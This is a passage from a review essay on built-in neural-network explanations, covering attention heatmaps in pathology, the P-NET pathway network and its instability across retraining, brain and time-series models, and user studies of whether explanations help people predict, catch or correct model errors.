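The last two methods are post hoc. One runs the model on a single patch and uses the prediction as that patch's score. The other, relevance propagation, starts from the model's final score and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer. Both did better than attention on every task. Hense and colleagues conclude that attention was faithful only for detecting cancer spread. That seems a little harsh, since attention also clearly beat random removal on two of the other tasks. For HPV, a virus that causes some head and neck cancers, attention was hardly better than random removal.

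One reason is that attention weights are never negative, so they can't mark tissue that counts against a diagnosis. Hense and colleagues showed this with collections of handwritten digits. A collection was positive if it contained more distinct digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9. Relevance propagation scored 0.91 at separating supporting digits from opposing ones, while attention scored 0.45, close to the 0.42 for randomly assigned scores.

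An attention heatmap doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the class score, but the network often computes this information itself. As in the text networks, a linear classifier's score is a weighted average of the scores that the patches would get alone, and the heatmap shows only the weights. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) instead ranks patches by a class score that its network computes for each patch before combining them. Removing the top 10% of patches lowered the AUC from 0.973 to 0.835, while removing a random 10% lowered it only to 0.961. An explanation taken from the network's own computation can therefore pass a removal test in pathology, at least for detecting cancer spread.

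Additive multiple instance learning, proposed by Javed and colleagues, scores each patch separately and adds up the scores, so the patch scores fully explain the last step. In Hense and colleagues' digit experiments, it performed worse than ordinary attention. Its AUC was 0.89 compared with 0.97 on the task above, and 0.77 compared with 0.88 on a task that required spotting pairs of consecutive digits. A real diagnosis may also depend on combinations of tissue that a sum can't represent.

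### A larger test of the heatmaps

Much the same group then ran a far larger comparison. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, covered 60 settings: ten datasets, two patch encoders and three ways of combining patches. The tasks included predicting survival and the activity of a gene. For each slide they removed patches twice, once from the least important upwards and once from the most important downwards, and compared the areas under the two curves:

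faithfulness = area (least important first) − area (most important first)

If the areas are 0.9 and 0.3, the heatmap scores 0.6. A random ranking should score about zero.

Attention was unfaithful in almost all settings and, overall, performed much like the random ranking. Among the seven methods, scoring one patch at a time had the best average rank (1.8), followed by relevance propagation (2.1) and integrated gradients (2.8). Attention and two simpler gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention was more competitive in classification than in the other tasks.

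This measure depends on the direction of each patch's influence, so attention scores lower because it lacks a sign, even where it finds the right tissue. Removing patches may also create unfamiliar inputs, since a slide reduced to its least relevant 2% of tissue may be unlike any slide in training, even if the model accepts so few patches. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that this can't happen, because these models accept any number of patches, but that seems too confident. The problem affects every method they compared, however, so it's unlikely to explain attention's poor ranking.

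*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* tests how adding and removing image patches changes predictions. It finds that attention maps often highlight regions with no direct influence on the output, and that models for detecting breast cancer spread may miss small tumours. Li and Su (2026) report in *GCE-MIL* that keeping only the patches selected by attention lowers macro-F1, the average F1 score over the classes, by 0.078, while removing those patches barely changes the prediction.

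Li and Su train the model to select patches that are both sufficient and necessary for its prediction. Across 81 combinations of model and dataset, macro-F1 rose by 0.024 on average, and removing the selected patches hurt predictions two to four times as much as before. The second result is less surprising than the first because training directly rewards it, but together they suggest that better explanations needn't reduce accuracy here.

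Pathologists have learned something about the models from the heatmaps that did well, but less about disease. In one case, a model wrongly predicted that a tumour was free of HPV. Relevance propagation showed evidence for the virus at the tumour's edge and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found many immune cells at the edge, a known but unreliable sign of HPV. This helped explain the error but didn't reveal new biology. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also showed that heatmaps from a model of gene activity can correlate with direct measurements of that activity across the tissue. They call this a proof of concept, and it is a better check than a pathologist's impression because the measurements don't depend on what looks plausible.

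Even a faithful heatmap doesn't show how a model combines its evidence. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how closely a model's behaviour follows readable rules about different kinds of tissue, but it is also post hoc.

### A network wired like a cell

Biologists who use a linear decoder for gene expression have to name its latent variables after training. *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes P-NET, a network whose parts are named before training. The first hidden layer has a node for each gene. Later layers have nodes for 3,007 biological pathways, which are groups of genes that work together, and for the broader processes they belong to. A gene is connected to a pathway only if a curated database lists the gene as a member.

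P-NET uses a tumour's mutations and gene copy numbers to predict whether it is a primary prostate tumour or a metastatic one that resists hormone treatment. On 1,013 tumours, it reached an AUC of 0.93 and outperformed logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. It also outperformed a fully connected network with the same number of parameters, most clearly with 500 or fewer training samples. On two outside groups of patients, it correctly classified 73% of primary and 80% of metastatic tumours.

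The named nodes are intrinsic, but the ranking of genes and pathways is post hoc. Elmarakeby and colleagues calculated it with DeepLIFT, which traces differences in the output back through the network. A node's name describes only where its inputs come from, and training doesn't require the "cell cycle" node to measure how active the cell cycle is.

Many of the top genes, such as AR, PTEN and TP53, were already known to drive prostate cancer. MDM4 was less expected, and the researchers tested it in the laboratory. In a screen of 17,255 gene sequences, making prostate cancer cells produce more MDM4 was associated with resistance to the drug enzalutamide. Disabling MDM4 with the gene-editing tool CRISPR slowed the growth of several cell lines. A drug that inhibits MDM4 worked better on cells with intact TP53, which makes sense because MDM4 suppresses TP53. However, the drug also inhibits the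 related protein MDM2, so this result is harder to interpret.

These experiments confirm that MDM4 matters in prostate cancer cells, which is much stronger evidence than agreement with known biology. They don't show that P-NET was necessary to find MDM4, because a simple count would reveal that extra copies of the gene were more common in resistant tumours than in primary ones. They also don't show that the rest of the ranking is reliable.

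### What happens when P-NET is trained again

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate, but a significant number of nodes received different importance scores from those in the published model. In two of the layers, the node originally ranked first usually ranked second. The problem was worse in DTox, another network wired from biological knowledge. Its importance scores had a correlation of 0.98 between some pairs of training runs but −0.98 between others, where the ranking had almost reversed.

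Averaging over many runs reduces this randomness, but it doesn't remove bias from the wiring. A node that many genes can reach has access to more information than one with few connections, so it may score highly whatever the disease. Esser-Skala and Fortelny measured this in two ways:

1. They gave P-NET artificial data in which every input predicted the answer perfectly. All genes were then equally informative, yet some nodes still scored much higher than others.
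2. They shuffled the labels, so that there was nothing real to learn. The scores still had a correlation of 0.48 with those from the real data.

They then compared each node's real score with its score on shuffled labels. AR and MDM4 stood out clearly from this background, which strengthens the case for the laboratory work on MDM4. TP53 did not stand out, so its high score isn't evidence that it matters in prostate cancer, though it may still be important. The wiring alone would give it a high score.

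The correction also made the results more specific to each disease. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET to predict metastasis in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. The original scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83 between cancers, so much the same pathways appeared important in each. After correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. They also reviewed 25 similar models and found that only one came with repeated training runs and only one with a shuffled-label control.

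P-NET's developers have since examined its stability. In *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model and compared the 20 most important genes from different runs. These lists were far less stable than those from random forests and support vector machines, models that were only slightly less accurate than P-NET.

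P-NET's pathway scores were more consistent than those of a network with the same number of random connections. Glettig and colleagues take this as a sign that P-NET's connections represent real biology. But Esser-Skala and Fortelny got reproducible scores even from shuffled labels, so the connections can produce consistent scores without any biological signal.

Another of their tests shows how easy it is to focus on results that make sense. When the new P-NET predicted TP53 mutations, its top genes were MDM2, CDKN1A and BAX, all closely linked to TP53. Its top three pathways in the first layer included DNA damage and cell death, as expected, but also the movement of AMPA receptors, which nerve cells use to receive signals. Glettig and colleagues discuss the expected pathways but not the AMPA receptor one.

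*Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) questions whether the biological wiring helps. It compares several pathway-based models with versions that have equally sparse but random connections, and finds similar accuracy and correlated rankings of important features. The advantage over dense networks may therefore come from having fewer connections. Pathway wiring can also cause a model to miss important genes, because a gene that isn't in the database can't contribute properly.

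### Brain regions and molecules

Functional MRI records activity across the brain, and researchers can turn a scan into a graph with regions as nodes and the strength of their connections as edges. BrainGNN (2021) is a popular graph network for such data. *Leveraging Brain Modularity Prior for Interpretable Representation Learning of fMRI* (2023) describes it as using graph layers to compute a state for each region, then pooling layers to reduce the graph to selected regions, which serve as the explanation.

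*Brain Networks and Intelligence* (2023) borrows from this design to predict intelligence scores. It reports the brain regions that the first pooling step keeps in nearly everyone. For fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, these were the middle temporal gyrus and the middle frontal gyrus. For the overall score there were 21, each kept in at least 95% of people.

These percentages are weaker evidence of agreement between people than they appear. The model for the overall score kept 78% of the regions, so even if it chose regions at random, it would keep each one in about 78% of people. Training also penalized the model for selecting different regions for different people, so the agreement partly reflects how the model was trained. *Pooling Regularized Graph Neural Network for fMRI Biomarker Analysis* (2020) presents a similar penalty as a way to choose between explanations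 for individuals and for groups.

Message passing creates a further problem because it comes before pooling in these designs. The intelligence model predicted best when it kept all the edges. If every region is linked to every other, one round of message passing can bring information from the whole brain into each region's state. A selected region may therefore reflect activity elsewhere, much as the state for "the" can contain information about "dreadful".

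*A deep learning model for data-driven discovery of functional connectivity* (2021) describes what appears to be a different model, also called BrainGNN, that distinguishes people with schizophrenia from healthy people. It selected the same 23 regions for every subject in both groups, which the paper takes as further evidence of their importance. Because the selection never changes, it can't be a code for the diagnosis, but it also can't explain why the model gave one person the diagnosis and not another. A comparison with 23 random regions would show whether the choice matters.

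Chemistry allows a stricter check because researchers can choose a rule and see whether the network recovers it. The B-cos networks of Groß and colleagues recovered the halogen-ring rule almost exactly. An intrinsic explanation can therefore recover a known chemical rule, though the result doesn't show whether it can discover an unknown one. Real compounds leave more room for error. In the AIDS dataset, for example, a compound's size is almost enough to predict its label.

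A chemist could test whether a highlighted group affects a molecule's activity by making the molecule without it and measuring the change. To find out whether the network relied on the group, the chemist would also have to run the network on the altered molecule. The experiments on MDM4 addressed only the molecules' actual activity.

### Weights on variables and on time

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) introduced a network that forecasts several steps ahead, for example electricity use for each hour of the next day. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) offers two intrinsic explanations, one about variables and one about time. At each time step it combines the variables as

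v₁f₁(x₁) + v₂f₂(x₂) + … + vₖfₖ(xₖ)

where each f is a small network for one variable and the weights v come from a softmax. An LSTM then processes these sums, and an attention layer combines information from different time steps. A user can read the weights v to see which variables the model favoured, and the attention weights to see which past hours it drew on.

The formula resembles the lender's additive model, but another network computes every weight from all the variables together. The weight on temperature can therefore carry information about the time of day. The TFT's sum is also only the input to the LSTM, whereas the lender's terms add up to the final score.

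A large weight doesn't even guarantee a large effect on that sum. Suppose "day of the week" has a weight of 0.7 and its processed value rises from 5.0 to 5.1 between Monday and Tuesday, which adds 0.07 to the sum. If temperature has a weight of 0.3 and its processed value rises from 1 to 4, it adds 0.9. A chart of the weights would rank day of the week first, although temperature accounts for almost all of the difference between the two days.

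The TFT also uses separate selection networks for fixed facts (such as a shop's location), past measurements, and future values that are already known (such as holidays). The weights add up to 1 within each group, so a weight of 0.5 on a holiday and 0.2 on last week's sales doesn't mean that the holiday mattered more.

The attention weights are hard to interpret for the same reason as those in text models. A peak at the same hour yesterday would fit the daily rhythm of electricity use, but the LSTM's state for that hour also contains information from the hours before it. The peak shows which state the model drew on, but the relevant event may have happened earlier.

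*Interpretable mixture of experts for time series prediction* (2024) uses the TFT as a building block for forecasting traffic in both recurrent and non-recurrent conditions, partly because the TFT's weights measure the "global" importance of each variable. Global importance describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, so it could hide the cases that matter most in traffic. For example, if an accident report is decisive on one day in a hundred and has a weight near zero on the others, its average weight will be tiny.

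Some checks on these weights are easy to run. The original work says that variable selection lets the TFT remove unnecessary noisy inputs. To test this, a developer could add a column of random numbers to the data and retrain the model several times. If the random column sometimes outranked real variables, the ranking would be hard to trust. If its weight always stayed near zero, that would support the claim about noise, but it wouldn't show that the model had ranked the real variables correctly.

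## Do built-in explanations help the people who use them?

An explanation can benefit its users in four ways, and each needs its own test. Take a loan officer who works with the lender's additive model. The list of contributions might help her to

1. predict the score that the next applicant will get,
2. notice when the model has made a mistake,
3. rely on the model to the right degree, by following it when it is more accurate than she is and overruling it when it isn't,
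4. correct the model, for example by replacing a wrong entry for debt to get a new score.

One benefit doesn't guarantee another. An officer who can predict every score may still not realize that some of them are wrong.

### Predicting the model's output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a transparent linear regression, not a neural network. Some participants saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model had either two features or eight. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

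Participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients predicted its output best, since they could calculate it themselves. In the first two experiments, those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with those who saw none.

There is less evidence that people can predict a self-explaining network's output. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of image classifiers on 950 people, in 19 studies of 50 participants each. One classifier, BagNet, scores small regions of a photo for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. Participants saw its heatmaps for four bird species and had to say which species it had chosen. The reddest map should have shown them the answer. They were right 50% of the time when BagNet's prediction was correct and 30% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. People apparently can't add up a heatmap by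 eye, even when the network's output is exactly that sum. Participants did better with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc heatmap method (69% and 54%), though it explained a different network.

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) divided 180 people into nine groups. All the groups saw bird photos with a network's predictions, and eight also saw explanations, with a different method for each group. Participants then judged which photos the network would classify correctly. Akula and Zhu call the results trust and reliance, but the results measure how well people predict the network's successes and failures.

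The five groups with heatmaps did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. Two other methods, one that explains a prediction by concepts such as stripes and one that shows what would have to change in the photo to get a different answer, worked better than the heatmaps. With about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit from heatmaps. The heatmaps came from methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, not from the weights of an attention layer, so the study's title is misleading and its results don't show whether learned attention weights help people.

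### Noticing mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate the price of an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, with a model's prediction to help them. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its prediction far too high. Participants who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, found the same result.

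Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In their fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Participants who saw the warning corrected the price more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

The model overprices this apartment because it ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The coefficients also don't point out this omission, since they list only what the model uses. Yet the researchers had designed the apartment by reading the coefficients and looking for a case where the model would fail. Transparency helped people who were searching for the model's weaknesses, even though it hindered people who were judging one apartment at a time.

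Kim and colleagues used two tasks to test whether people notice the network's mistakes. In one, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct species. The table shows the results for bird photos. The last column covers only photos that the network classified correctly.

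| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (post-hoc) | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 46% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 55% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 34% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but they didn't test a group without explanations, so we can't tell how many wrong predictions participants would have believed without them. The built-in explanations had no consistent advantage. BagNet and ProtoPNet did best at making correct predictions more believable than wrong ones, while Grad-CAM did best when participants had to choose between species. When the network's own prediction was wrong, participants found the correct species only 26% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32% with BagNet.

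ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are prototype networks that compare parts of a photo with patches from training images. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether one of them is present in the photo. Participants had to make the last two of these decisions themselves, and they got both right 34% of the time. If the two answers were independent, they got each one right about 58% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. They understood decision trees, scoring 86.5% on a simple example, but they had trouble because they judged similarity differently from the network. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with its scores.

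*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the networks' activation values and sorted prototypes by class, which isn't how many of these networks make decisions. The criticism is fair, but the full explanations would have been much harder to read. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, and participants in pilot studies found the complete process overwhelming.

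### Relying on it to the right degree

A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If a person first estimates 215, sees the model's prediction of 205 and changes the answer to 207, the weight given to the prediction is 8/10 = 0.8. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in this weight between the transparent two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. In the first experiment, participants said they were more confident in the transparent model, but they didn't follow it more closely.

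Weight of advice doesn't show whether the advice was worth taking, so *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) also compares the person's accuracy with the model's. Suppose a pregnancy has lasted 200 days and a clinician's first estimate is 215. If the model estimates 205, relying on it is appropriate and ignoring it is under-reliance. If the model estimates 225, relying on it is over-reliance.

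Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated how far along pregnancies were from ultrasound images. They first worked alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with its explanations as well. The model was a prototype network, so the explanations were built in. Each participant judged 65 images at each stage.

| | Alone | With predictions | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
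| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The predictions clearly helped. The explanations raised confidence by a small but statistically significant amount, and didn't significantly change error or reliance. Trust in the model fell, though not significantly. With only ten participants, the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Practice may also have contributed to the lower error in the last stage.

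Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after they saw explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but Nicolson and colleagues found no factor measurable beforehand, such as experience or attitude to AI, that predicted who would benefit.

The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. Participants in the pricing experiments would also have done better by copying the model on typical apartments. But clinicians don't normally estimate the length of a pregnancy by eye, so they may rely on a model differently in their usual work.

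Most other evidence from medicine concerns explanations in general. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review which found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can increase clinicians' trust, while confusing ones can reduce it. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, clinicians said that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and on who is making it. One nurse wanted less detail about a bed allocation than about a possible case of pneumonia, and another thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. The interviews don't show whether clinicians would make better decisions if they got the explanations they want.

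### Correcting the model

Letting users correct the model is the benefit that depends most on the explanation being built in. If a user changes a concept score in a concept bottleneck model, the network computes a new answer from that score, whereas editing a post-hoc heatmap does not affect the answer.

Developers often don't involve users when they test whether built-in explanations help. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a classifier that works from a written caption of each image. To simulate "human intervention", the researchers added a concept typical of the correct class to each caption. This raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on images from the classes the classifier most often got wrong. The gain confirms that the classifier uses the caption, but the researchers chose each concept by looking up the right answer, which a real user wouldn't have.

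Real users also make mistakes. Suppose a network correctly detects hooked beaks in 90 of 100 photos, while a user would get 80 right. If the user's answer always replaces the network's, the number of correct concepts falls to 80. If the user is instead asked about only the ten photos where the network is least certain, and gets eight right where the network got five, the number rises to 93. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) therefore limits how many concepts a user may correct, and notes that the value of corrections depends on which concepts and cases people are asked to check.

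*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports studies with experts and lay people. The expert study was too small to show statistically significant differences. Among lay people, corrections increased accuracy only when the model was inaccurate. Overall, the paper finds no statistically significant gain in accuracy from corrections and warns that they can lead people to trust a model too much.

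The largest study here, Bogani's *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), gives more encouraging results. It tested concept bottlenecks on two yes-or-no classification tasks with 705 participants. People working with a bottleneck could be more accurate than people working alone or with an unexplained model, and the ability to change concepts contributed most to the improvement. But accuracy improved only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively used the controls. Bogani also warns that users may lose trust in a model when they see it get concepts wrong.

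These conditions are hard to meet, because the concepts in a difficult task are often hard to identify too. Almudévar and colleagues found that corrections can also backfire if the concept scores leak information.

### What the ratings of Steerling's concepts measure

Steerling-8B's users can also intervene by steering it with concepts, but a language model, not people, judged the results. The human study by Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs concerned only the names in the concept library. For each concept, the researchers listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label:

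lift = frequency of the word in those passages / its frequency in all passages

If "goalkeeper" is one word in 1,000 in passages about football and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100.

In the first phase, nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They suggested names and rated how clearly each list formed a single concept. The average rating was 3.52 out of 5. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases and rated 17% incoherent or noisy.

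In the second phase, eight people rated the names blind, giving the library's own names an average of 3.98 and names written by people 3.50. The names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 and 2.08, so the raters were not just approving anything that sounded plausible. The comparison with human names is not entirely fair, because the people who wrote them saw only the word lists, while the language model that named the library's concepts saw 50 to 100 of the original tags for each cluster.

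The word lists came from passages that the labelling system had assigned to each concept, not from Steerling's activations. A good score therefore shows that a name suits the library's concept, but not that Steerling uses the concept in that sense. Participants did not predict outputs, look for errors, decide whether to trust answers or correct them, so the study provides no evidence for any of the four benefits. All four require readable names, but a user who understands "football" may still not know whether its contribution to an answer is a good or bad sign.

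### Faithful but unhelpful, unfaithful but convincing

A faithful explanation can be too long for its users, as the eight coefficients were for people pricing apartments. Larger networks can make this worse because they often contain more to read.

An explanation can also fail to match how its users reason. A prototype network might base its estimate on a patch of tissue that resembles one from a 30-week pregnancy, while a sonographer looks for particular anatomical features. Some of the clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study found the explanations very confusing, and the researchers suspect that this mismatch reduced their trust.

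An intrinsic explanation may also give users nothing they can act on. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* lists "actionable" among five needs that explanations should meet, along with real-time, accurate, human-interpretable and consistent. If a heatmap shows that a network focused on the wrong part of a scan, a clinician can ignore the prediction but usually can't redirect the network. A concept bottleneck at least lets the clinician change a concept score.

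An unfaithful explanation can still raise users' confidence, because they see the explanation but not the computation behind it. They can judge only whether it looks sensible, which is why crowd workers in 2019 preferred attention weights that were less faithful. A heatmap centred on a bird's head looks reasonable whether or not the network used the head. It may also discourage further checking, because it gives the user an apparent reason to accept the answer.

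Researchers could separate the effect of faithfulness from that of merely having an explanation by giving a third group equally plausible explanations that don't match the network's computation. If these users became just as confident and made equally good decisions, the benefit wouldn't come from faithfulness. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nicolson and colleagues included such a group.
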